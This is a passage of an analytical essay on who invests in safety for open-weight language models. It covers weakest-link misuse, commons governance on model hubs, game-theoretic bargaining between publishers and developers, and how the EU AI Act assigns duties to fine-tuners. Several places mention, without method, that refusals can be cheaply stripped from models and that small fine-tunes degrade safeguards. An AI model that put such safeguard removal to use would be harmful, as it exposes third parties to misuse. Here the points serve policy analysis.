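Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the least protected copy. If 99 of 100 equally capable copies refuse dangerous requests, he will use the one that answers them, and making the other 99 safer won't stop him. Thousands of models with their refusals deliberately removed are already public, so many developers may be unable to stop such a person by making their own models safer.

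In the share-of-loss example, a safeguard on any of the 99 protected copies would save the group nothing, because L is now zero. Even a developer that bore all the losses from misuse would have no reason to spend 10 on it, and doing so would leave the group 10 worse off. A free rider, by contrast, declines to pay for something that would benefit the group. A fine can make a free rider pay for that benefit, but here it would only make developers waste money.

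Hirshleifer found that weakest-link problems are relatively mild, but his result is about people who all want the public good. In Varian's model, identical developers reach the best level of effort regardless of their number, provided they settle on the best of several possible outcomes. When costs differ, the developer with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio, so reliability falls as the group grows. Some open-weight developers want models without refusals, so their ratio is zero or negative.

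Varian also considers a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. The attacker gives up if the attacker's cost of effort, relative to the potential gain, is higher than the defender's. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. Publishers are at a disadvantage in such a contest because removing refusals is usually much cheaper than training a model to refuse, and one successful attacker can supply everyone who wants an unprotected copy.

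Some safeguards against misuse are still worthwhile. Cornes (2007) treats the strict weakest-link rule as the extreme case of a "weaker link", where the lowest effort matters most but other people's efforts still count. Not everyone who tries to misuse a model searches for the least protected copy. If 100 people try a popular model for something harmful and 70 give up when it refuses, its safeguards have stopped 70 attempts even though unprotected copies exist. A safeguard also matters more if the unprotected copies are less capable than the protected model. When a new model has a dangerous new ability, there may be no unprotected equivalent yet, so its safeguards can be valuable until someone removes them or releases a comparable model without them.

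Kapoor and colleagues recommend judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. Developers can judge safeguards similarly, by asking how much harder misuse would be if their own model were better protected. But a hundred developers could each truthfully answer that protecting their one copy would make no difference, even if protecting all hundred would prevent a great deal of harm. An agreement among them could then prevent far more harm than any of them could alone, as long as it covered every copy.

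### Accidents

Safeguards against accidents don't depend on other developers in this way, because a firm that tests its email assistant protects its own patients whatever its competitors do. The firm may also bear a large share of the loss. If it would bear 30% of an expected loss of 100, it gains from spending 10 to check the doses in its draft emails.

A redistributor has less at stake, since the patients don't know who compressed the model and have paid that person nothing. Commons theory therefore predicts that firms with identifiable customers will spend more on accident safeguards than redistributors will. Counts of safety notes in model cards can't test this prediction, because they don't separate accidents from misuse.

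Within a single chain, the parties' efforts do combine. The chat template is a weakest-link good, because any redistributor can lose it. A final check for dangerous doses is closer to a best-shot good, because it can catch an error no matter who introduced it. Each party may therefore hope that another will supply the check. The firm at the end of the chain is usually best placed to do so, because it can see the patients' emails and the finished drafts.

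Varian's recommendations for fines and liability depend on how efforts combine. When reliability depends on total effort, he would fine whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply an amount equal to the others' losses. When it depends on the weakest link, he recommends a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took less care than a set standard, because making them pay for every failure does not generally produce the right level of effort. Neither approach will do much about misuse if the courts can't reach the person who released the least protected copy.

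### Ostrom's principles on a model hub

Ostrom's work suggests that developers might be able to govern themselves. Zhou and Ianchenko tested her principles on two negative commons in computing, the Linux operating system and electronic waste. In Linux, programmers gain status when the project accepts their code, but that code may contain bugs that harm all users.

The two cases turned out very differently. Maintainers, who are volunteers and employees, must approve every change to Linux, and Zhou and Ianchenko found all eight principles in how they work. The main rules for waste come from the Basel Convention, a treaty with 191 parties. Over half of the parties failed to report harmonised statistics in 2013, and exporters can avoid the rules by describing waste as used goods.

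A model hub has some of the same boundary problems as the waste trade. It can decide who may upload a model, but it can't keep the model from spreading to other sites. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that limits on who may use a model's weights are hard to enforce. The definition of a harmful model is also unclear. An uploader can describe a model that doesn't refuse requests as a tool for security research, and sometimes that will be true.

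Monitoring is more promising. Hubs hold the files and could run standard safety tests on the most popular models. If 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads, that would mean testing about 45,000 of three million models, which is still a lot of work. These tests wouldn't show how people use the models, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest that companies that host models for customers could help track use, since they know which models they are running.

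Hubs also have the tools for graduated sanctions. A hub could first ask an uploader to correct a model card, then add a warning, restrict downloads, remove the model and finally close the account. Linux maintainers often start gently. Zhou and Ianchenko read 53 email threads in which maintainers had rejected a change. The most common theme was a suggested fix, which came up 22 times, while bad faith came up 12 times. Linux imposed its harshest penalty in 2021, when it banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs.

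These sanctions work well partly because Linux has a main version that most people use. If maintainers reject buggy code, it never reaches those people. Open-weight models have no such main version, since each derivative is a separate product that anyone can download directly.

A hub could still reduce accidents, because developers who want customers have good reason to stay on a popular platform and follow its rules. It would do less to prevent misuse, because the people it most needs to control can leave. The evidence from Linux is also limited. Zhou and Ianchenko compared only two very different cases and did not measure how much the principles contributed to the results. Linux may owe some of its success to other advantages, such as companies that pay people to work on it.

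### Objections to the commons analogy

The theory of the commons adds little to some of these problems, because one identifiable firm causes the whole harm. If a firm sells an unsafe email assistant and a patient dies, the firm has harmed someone else, which economists call an externality. The theory is more useful when losses depend on many developers at once or fall on the developers themselves, because it can then explain why developers who would all benefit from better safeguards still fail to provide them.

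Ostrom's successful groups also had a stronger motive to prevent harm than many AI developers have. Fishers who empty a lake lose their livelihoods, while developers whose models help criminals may lose nothing. Developers could also make an agreement that protects their reputation but leaves the public exposed, such as one to keep incidents quiet. Outsiders therefore need some influence over the rules, through governments or in other ways.

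Hardin's analogy can also make derivatives look worse than they are. An extra cow gives the other herdsmen nothing, whereas a new derivative can help people the publisher never considered. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with supporting innovation, research and competition, and some derivatives are themselves safety filters. Limiting the number of derivatives, as a village might limit cattle, would sacrifice these benefits. The commons argument supports improving safeguards, which can be done without reducing the number of models.

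Researchers also disagree about the size of L for misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies did not clearly establish the marginal risk of open models. Models have become much more capable since then, so the risk may now be higher. But anyone who says that developers underinvest in preventing misuse still has to show that the developers' safeguards would have made a difference.

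Lack of money may explain some missing safeguards better than lack of incentive. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety work needs steady investment, which volunteer communities and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide. A hobbyist with $50 can't buy a $10,000 evaluation, even if he would willingly pay for all the harm it might prevent. The threat of a fine might stop him from releasing models, but it wouldn't get the evaluation done, whereas a grant or a free test might.

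Finally, people are often less selfish than the model assumes. Harrison and Hirshleifer write that "far less free riding actually occurs than traditional theory predicts". Volunteers like bartowski already give away useful files, which a developer who cared only about wᵢL would hardly bother to make. A more realistic condition for investing is

wᵢL + gᵢ > c

where gᵢ is the value the developer places on doing good work, helping others or earning respect. For the small developer in the example, gᵢ would have to be more than 9.9, so almost the entire decision depends on it. Hubs can influence this term through what they choose to display. Download counts and trending lists reward people for making popular models, and a visible record of good safety tests could give them a similar reason to make safer ones.

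## Bargaining models of safety investment between publisher and downstream developer

A publisher and a downstream developer can share the income from a finished product. Each then has a reason to make the product safer, but also a reason to leave that work to the other. Researchers have studied this as a game in which each party chooses what benefits it most, given what it expects the other to do. Their results depend heavily on whether the publisher earns anything from the product, and publishers of open-weight models often don't.

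### A game with shared revenue

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between a publisher and a developer. They first agree how to split the revenue. The publisher then brings an AI model to some level of safety, and the developer makes it safer and sells the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product. If either player quits, both get nothing.

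Let x be the safety that the publisher adds and y the safety that the developer adds, so that the product's final safety is x + y. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, and the publisher's share of that revenue is δ, a number between 0 and 1. The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for the publisher and the developer. Costs rise with the square of the safety added, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The payoffs are

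publisher: δr(x + y) − c₀x²

developer: (1 − δ)r(x + y) − c₁y²

The easiest way to solve the game is to start with the last move. By the time the developer decides, x is fixed. A little more safety earns the developer (1 − δ)r per unit and costs it 2c₁y per unit, so it stops when the two are equal:

y = (1 − δ)r / 2c₁

This formula does not contain x, so the developer adds the same amount whatever the publisher has done. The publisher can predict this, and stops when its own share of the revenue equals its own cost of adding more:

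x = δr / 2c₀

The developer therefore adds less safety than the publisher exactly when (1 − δ)/c₁ is smaller than δ/c₀. This can happen because the developer gets a small share of the revenue or because safety costs it more. For instance, if they split the revenue equally and the developer's costs are four times the publisher's, the developer adds a quarter as much safety.

The party that adds less safety can still spend more on it. Suppose r and c₀ are 1, c₁ is 2, and the publisher gets 40% of the revenue. The publisher then adds 0.2 units of safety at a cost of 0.04, while the developer adds 0.15 units at a cost of 0.045.

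Both players also invest less than would be best for the two of them together, because part of the revenue from each player's effort goes to the other. A single firm would keep all the revenue and choose x = r/2c₀ and y = r/2c₁. With an equal split, each player invests half as much. The best level for society could be higher still, since neither payoff includes harm to third parties.

The same logic suggests that longer chains fall further short of the safety a single firm would provide. If three parties split the revenue equally and r and every cost constant are 1, each adds about 0.17 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. A single firm doing all three jobs would reach 1.5. The gap is partly due to the assumption that every new party can add its first units of safety cheaply, which won't hold if they all run the same tests. But a volunteer redistributor such as bartowski, who gets no share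 of the revenue, would add nothing in this game however cheap the safeguards were.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues work through an example in which r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the players split the revenue equally. Without any rules, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each player receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the developer to sell only products with a safety of at least 0.49. This rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, even though the product already exceeds the minimum. The publisher can now choose to add nothing, which leaves the developer to supply all 0.49 or abandon the product. Supplying it costs the developer 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245. The developer complies because it keeps 0.0049, while abandoning the product would earn it nothing. The publisher collects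 0.245 without spending anything.

Before the rule, the publisher could not profitably have stopped investing. If it had added nothing, the developer would have added only its usual 0.25, and the publisher's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. The publisher kept investing to avoid an unsafe product that earned little, and the rule removes that risk. Laufer and colleagues call this result "backfiring".

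A fall of 0.01 is tiny, but a lower floor can reduce safety more. A publisher that adds nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds its original payoff of 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety, by almost a quarter if it is just above 0.375. If the floor is below 0.375, the publisher prefers to keep investing.

The range of harmful floors is wider when the publisher gets more of the revenue. If its share is 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire, but if its share is 80%, floors from about 0.30 to 0.5 do. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which the players share the revenue has at least one floor that backfires.

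### Floors for both players

Suppose the regulator instead requires the publisher to add at least 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Both players then do exactly what the rules require, which is also what a single firm would have chosen. Each gets a payoff of 0.25, up from 0.1875.

The players could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more. Once the publisher has added 0.5, the developer earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. The publisher can foresee this, so it has no reason to add 0.5. A rule makes the promise believable because the developer can no longer break it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

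This table compares the results, along with those of two other rules, using the same formulas and an equal split:

| Rule | Publisher adds | Developer adds | Final safety | Publisher's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
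| Publisher must add 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Publisher must add 0.5, product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the developer alone makes the product as safe as the pair of rules does. But the publisher then invests only enough in safety to keep the developer from quitting, so the developer makes no profit and any unexpected expense would drive it out. A rule for the publisher alone also raises safety, but at the publisher's expense. In this example, the main advantage of regulating both is that the safety work costs less in total and both players gain.

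Laufer and colleagues also analyse a version in which the players invest in performance as well as safety. One example has a single publisher and three developers in different fields, which is closer to how people use a popular open-weight model. A safety floor of 1.2 for the developers alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the publisher prevented this. In other examples where the rule applied only to the developer, the publisher invested only in performance, leaving all the safety work to the developer.

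### When the players bargain over the split

These calculations fix the revenue split at 50:50, but a new rule could change the deal the players make. In their appendix, Laufer and colleagues let the players choose the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. Without a rule, this is still 50:50. With a floor of 0.49 for the developer, the publisher gets 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%.

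The publisher then adds 0.245 instead of nothing. The developer also adds 0.245, and its payoff is zero. Safety still falls to 0.49, so the backfiring effect remains, but the publisher no longer stops investing altogether.

A developer seems unlikely to accept a deal that leaves it with nothing, unless the publisher paid it in some other way. Economists often use Nash bargaining instead, in which the players choose the split that maximises the product of their payoffs. In this example, that split gives the publisher only about 26% of the revenue. The publisher adds nothing, the developer adds 0.49, and each gets a payoff of about 0.125. Both are worse off than they were without the rule. Laufer and colleagues also report backfiring in simulations with Nash bargaining and two other common bargaining solutions.

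How the players bargain therefore determines who invests in safety and who profits, but not whether safety falls. Two other assumptions matter more for open-weight models. One is that the developer never makes the AI model less safe, but fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. Suppose fine-tuning removes 0.1 units of safety. This loss doesn't change what another unit would earn or cost the developer, so without a rule the developer still adds 0.25, and the product ends up at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

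The other assumption is that customers pay for safety. This is reasonable for many accidents, since a clinic will pay more for an email assistant that doesn't invent dosages, but less so for misuse, because refusals can put off paying customers. If safeguards against misuse earn no revenue, r is zero and neither player invests in them, so a weak rule can't cause either to cut back.

### When downstream firms make up the difference

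*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches different conclusions using a game with one publisher and several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The publisher first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm does further safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation, but do not cost the publisher anything directly.

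Let n be the number of training examples the publisher uses and k the number a firm adds. The firm's examples suit its own product better, so the publisher's n examples are worth only n^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The firm chooses k to minimise the sum of its losses from accidents and its spending on training:

Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk

Here b is the size of the accident costs, A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, β is how quickly accidents become rarer with more training, and λ is the price of an example. The firm keeps adding examples until another one would save less than λ. This happens when the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

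k_m = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm therefore adds whatever the publisher has not already supplied:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5:

| Publisher's examples | Their worth to the firm | Examples the firm adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

If real firms behave like this, a developer that spends little on safeguards may simply have started from a well-prepared model, and a publisher's extra work often doesn't make the product safer. As the publisher goes from 900 examples to 10,000, the developer saves money but the total stays at 100. The total rises only once the publisher does more than the developer would have wanted.

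In the game with shared revenue, by contrast, the developer did not respond to the publisher's effort. The results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume that every unit of safety brings in the same revenue, while Tsoy assumes that the first examples prevent many accidents and later ones prevent fewer. Under Tsoy's assumption, a firm that starts with a safer model has less to gain from improving it.

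### Competition and the publisher's share

A firm that reduces its accident costs can profitably sell more, partly by taking customers from its competitors. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy shows that competing firms therefore aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which ranges from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A firm's own profit is more sensitive to its costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

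(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With ten firms and γ at 0.5, this factor is 4. If β is 1, k_m rises with the square root of the factor, so each firm aims for twice the level that would maximize industry profit.

This doesn't mean the product is safer than it should be. Tsoy also calculates the safety level that maximises the combined gains of the firms and their customers, and in this example the firms exceed it by only about 3%. That calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Including this harm raises the best safety level if training can prevent most of it. If much of it is unavoidable, the best level can fall, because safety training lowers the firms' costs and they then sell more products that sometimes cause harm.

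Competition also reduces the profits that a firm can protect by avoiding accidents. With the same figures, increasing the number of firms from two to ten lowers k_m by about a third. Each of the ten firms invests more than would be best for their combined profit, but less than each firm did when there were two.

The publisher's incentives are different because one round of its training benefits every firm. It pays the full cost but gets back only part of what the firms save. If the publisher charges a flat fee and has half the bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5, it uses only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still add some themselves. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, after the publisher has decided how much to invest.

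However, Tsoy finds that the publisher does not always invest too little. If its training is so extensive that the firms add nothing, its fees reflect how much each firm wants to beat its competitors. In a very competitive market, this could lead the publisher to invest more than is best for the industry.

### Why weak rules do not backfire in the second game

Suppose a regulator requires the firms in the table to reach at least 80. They already want to reach 100, so the rule changes nothing. If the publisher did less, the firms would make up the difference up to 100 with or without the rule. Unlike in the game with shared revenue, the publisher therefore cannot use the rule to pass on work that the firms would otherwise have left undone.

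The order of events also matters because the publisher negotiates its fees after investing. If it invests less, the firms face higher costs and it has to accept lower fees. Tsoy attributes the lack of backfiring to his more detailed treatment of competition and bargaining, and to replacing the quadratic costs in the earlier game.

A floor of 120 would force the firms to do more. The publisher would do at least as much as before, since its examples could now save the firms money up to 120. But the firms would earn less from using the AI model, and a strict enough floor would make them stop using it. Tsoy likewise finds that a moderate floor on the publisher never lowers total investment, but one set too high could drive the publisher out of the market.

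Which game is more realistic depends largely on whether downstream developers make up for a less safe parent model when no rule requires it. Neither paper tests this with data. A firm with many customers to lose might well make up for the parent's weaknesses, but only if it noticed them. Both games assume that everyone knows exactly how safe the AI model is, which is hard to reconcile with the unstable test results Fraser and colleagues found. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often regarded such work as someone else's job, which also suggests that many safety problems would go unfixed.

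Tsoy has other reasons to limit his claims. His game covers common errors that become rarer with more training, and he excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that the firms are alike and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

### Openness rules and fine-tuning effort

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a game in which the publisher chooses how open to make its AI model. Openness, ω, runs from 0 for a model that the publisher doesn't release to 1 for one with everything public and no restrictions on use. The developer then fine-tunes the model to improve its performance. If q₀ is the original performance and q the performance after fine-tuning, the developer chooses

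q = q₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − hω)/2

where h is the cost of running the model and δ is again the publisher's bargained share of the revenue. With δ at 0.5 and h at 0.01, the developer improves performance by about 0.19 if the model is half open and by about 0.50 if it is fully open. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper and lets the developer keep more of the revenue, although the developer then has to pay to run the model.

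A regulator can encourage openness by penalising publishers whose models fall below a threshold, θ. Legal exemptions for open models have a similar effect, because only closed models then bear the cost of compliance. The publisher keeps its model closed if the penalty is less than

θ(q₀ + (δ − ε − h)q)

where ε is the reputation it gains from openness. The expression in brackets is what the publisher gives up by opening the model, namely the cost of a release and its share of the revenue, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on running costs. If fine-tuning changes performance little, a model that performs ten times as well needs a penalty ten times as large.

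In one example with a weak model, a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 lead the publisher to open it. Performance after fine-tuning rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the publisher's payoff from 0.048 to 0.058, and the developer's from 0.048 to 0.109. With stronger models, an effective rule mostly transfers money from the publisher to the developer. A penalty that is too small costs the publisher money without making its model more open.

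All of this effort goes into performance, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. If customers pay for safety as they do for performance, greater openness should encourage developers to invest in both. If they don't, openness could produce more fine-tuned models with weakened refusals.

### When the publisher gives the model away

The two safety games assume that the publisher earns money when others use its AI model. Suppose Alibaba receives nothing when clinics pay for the email assistant built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the game with shared revenue, the publisher's share δ is then zero, so the publisher adds no safety and the developer adds r/2c₁.

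Under free release, with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1, the developer adds 0.5 to safety by itself, so the product is as safe as with an equal split. The work costs twice as much because one party does all of it. But if safety costs the developer four times as much as the publisher, free release lowers the product's safety from about 0.31 to 0.125. Higher downstream costs seem more realistic for safeguards such as filtering the original training data.

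Backfiring does not occur in this case, because the publisher has no safety investment to withdraw. But a rule that required the publisher to invest in safety could lead it not to release the model at all, since it would then have costs and no income.

Tsoy briefly considers open-weight models in an appendix. He assumes that a firm gets such a model with only basic safety, so the firm does nearly all of the training needed to reach k_m. In the earlier table, the firm would still reach 100. The product is less safe only if a paid publisher would have raised the total above 100, as in the row where it is 120.

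Publishers of free models do invest in safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, so they must have reasons that the basic games leave out. Some still earn money from their models. Qiu and colleagues mention paid support and commercial licences for otherwise free models, which would make δ small but not zero. For the rest, the most likely explanations are reputation, the law and their own hosted products.

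Reputation can replace revenue as a publisher's reason to invest in safety. Suppose a publisher receives no share of the revenue but values each unit of safety at 0.5 because safety improves its reputation. With r and both costs at 1, the publisher adds 0.25 units of safety, as it did with an equal split of revenue, and the developer adds 0.5. The effect of a weak rule then depends on whose safety contribution the public notices.

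If the publisher's reputation depends on the finished product, regulating the developer backfires again. The product's safety is 0.75 without a rule, and a floor of 0.7 on the developer lowers it because the publisher can add nothing and still get most of the benefit. If the publisher's reputation depends on the model it released, it adds 0.25 whatever rule the developer faces, and the product's safety stays at 0.75. Real publishers probably care about both the finished product and the released model.

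Legal duties can make a publisher invest even if it gains nothing from safety itself, but the publisher still needs a reason to release the model. With the reputational benefit in this example, it would accept a required addition of up to about 0.81 and withhold the model if the requirement were higher.

Liability also works differently when the publisher charges no fees. Tsoy shows that if a regulator moves part of the existing cost of accidents from the firms to a publisher that charges fees, investment and profits stay the same, because the publisher raises its fees to match. A publisher that gives its model away cannot do this, so it would have to bear the cost, invest more in safety or stop releasing models.

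A third explanation is that a company selling access to an AI model on its own servers has to train it to behave well for paying customers. If the company later releases the same weights, they include that safety training at almost no extra cost. Work on one model can also help with another, as when OpenAI reused GPT-4o's data filters for gpt-oss.

If publishers invest in safeguards mainly to protect their own hosted products, we would expect them to choose safeguards that their paying customers also need and neglect those that matter only when outsiders can modify the weights. The technical reports that Casper and colleagues reviewed offer weak support for this, since they covered data selection far more often than tests of tampered versions. But hosted products don't easily explain why OpenAI tested hostile modifications of gpt-oss. Concern about its reputation or expected regulation seems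 a more likely reason.

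## How the law divides responsibility along the chain

The law can push developers to invest in safeguards by imposing duties before anyone is hurt, with fines for neglecting them, or by making developers compensate victims afterwards. In the European Union, the duties fall mainly on publishers and the compensation mainly on firms that sell finished products. Someone in the middle of the chain who fine-tunes a model and gives it away often escapes both.

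### Duties on publishers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets these terms. It generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is more than 10²³ and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

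A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results, and give separate documentation to firms that build on the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Below that level, the rules for general-purpose models require a publisher to describe its model but not to make it safer.

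These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers of models already on the market when the duties began, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a recall, but recalling an open-weight model would stop only the official downloads.

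Hubs have none of these duties for models that other people upload. In the Commission's example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, and the owner of the repository is not.

### What publishers of open models need not do

Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do not have to keep documentation for regulators, supply it to downstream firms or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

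To qualify for the exemption, a publisher must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission would refuse the exemption to a model whose licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to negotiate separately. It accepts proportionate restrictions that protect public safety. A publisher may sell optional support but may not offer the model only through a paid website.

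Under the exemption, a publisher must still make public what its model can do, where its limits are and how to build it into a product. It doesn't have to disclose how it tested the model or what it found, though a downstream developer could use that documentation. The email firm that builds on an exempt model could therefore have a legal right to less information than a competitor that pays for access to a closed one.

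Even a well-known model can fall below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its own examples. The true total could be higher, because the Commission also counts some of the computing used to generate training data. But on this estimate the Act would not presume systemic risk, so OpenAI's tests of hostile modifications went beyond what these rules would have required.

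### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. The Commission considers them one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For many language models, training compute is approximately

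C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words on which the model trains. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with a modification that just reaches the threshold and with fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. The costs assume H100 chips at half their peak speed and $2 an hour. Real training is often less efficient, so they are probably too low.

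| | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 404,000 | $809,000 |
| Modification at the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 135,000 | $270,000 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.27 | $0.54 |

The fine-tuning job would need 500,000 times as much compute to make its developer a provider. Yet in some experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to degrade safety severely. At 500 tokens each, those examples would take only 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold.

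A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the model in the table, the fixed threshold is about a seventh of the usual one, but still some 70,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning job.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers will cross either threshold. Those who do must document only their own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, they take on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

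Responsibility for a smaller modification is less clear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible. That would be strange for open weights, because a provider such as Alibaba cannot document a fine-tune it does not know about. Orrick also notes an exception for a company that markets a modified model under its own name. Many derivatives carry their maker's name, so a broad reading of this exception would undo much of the protection that the Commission meant to give small developers. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

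### Whether compute is the right trigger

Compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before starting work, without any safety tests. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Compute suits some of the duties it triggers, too. Adding 10 million tokens hardly changes the summary of the training data, but 5 trillion is a great deal of new material, which may matter to copyright holders.

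Training compute is a poor guide to who should check a model's safeguards. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the link between compute and safety is weaker still. Deliberately removing a model's refusals can require no further training. Merging models requires none either, although the Commission counts the compute behind merged weights when it assesses systemic risk.

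Small modifications can also make a model much more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a developer could make a model substantially more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold.

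The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a chain of modifications that together use more than a third of the original compute when no single developer does. For example, four developers could each add a tenth, giving the final model 40% more training compute than the original.

A legislator could instead use a change in behaviour as the trigger, such as a ten-point fall in a model's refusal rate. Developers would then have to test their models to find out whether the law applied to them, and two tests of the same model, both done in good faith, might give different results. Williams and colleagues also consider a general criterion that would cover developers who have reason to believe they have raised risk to an unacceptable level. This could cover someone who advertises the removal of safeguards against dangerous requests, and it wouldn't require every hobbyist to run a benchmark.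 But honest developers can't be sure in advance what a regulator will consider unacceptable.

### Duties on firms that build products

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use. *General-purpose AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, explains that a company offering a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of that system even if someone else trained the model. The firm that sells the email assistant is therefore the provider of that system, although Alibaba remains the provider of the original model.

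The firm's duties depend largely on what it intends the assistant to do. Strict rules on testing, documentation and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices. A program that recommends treatment could fall into this category, but one that drafts appointment reminders probably would not. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance that treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Claiming that the assistant can handle any patient enquiry could therefore subject the firm to the strict rules and the cost of complying with them.

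Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies it, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a clinic bought the assistant for appointment reminders and reconfigured it to recommend treatment, the clinic could take over the provider's duties. The original provider would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

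Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Taken literally, this would require a firm that downloads Qwen for a high-risk product to have an agreement with Alibaba, which may not know that the firm exists.

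A publisher can also shift responsibility for the model itself downstream by clearly forbidding its distribution and use in the EU. If a firm nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission would treat that firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to comply with duties written for a provider that knows how the model was trained.

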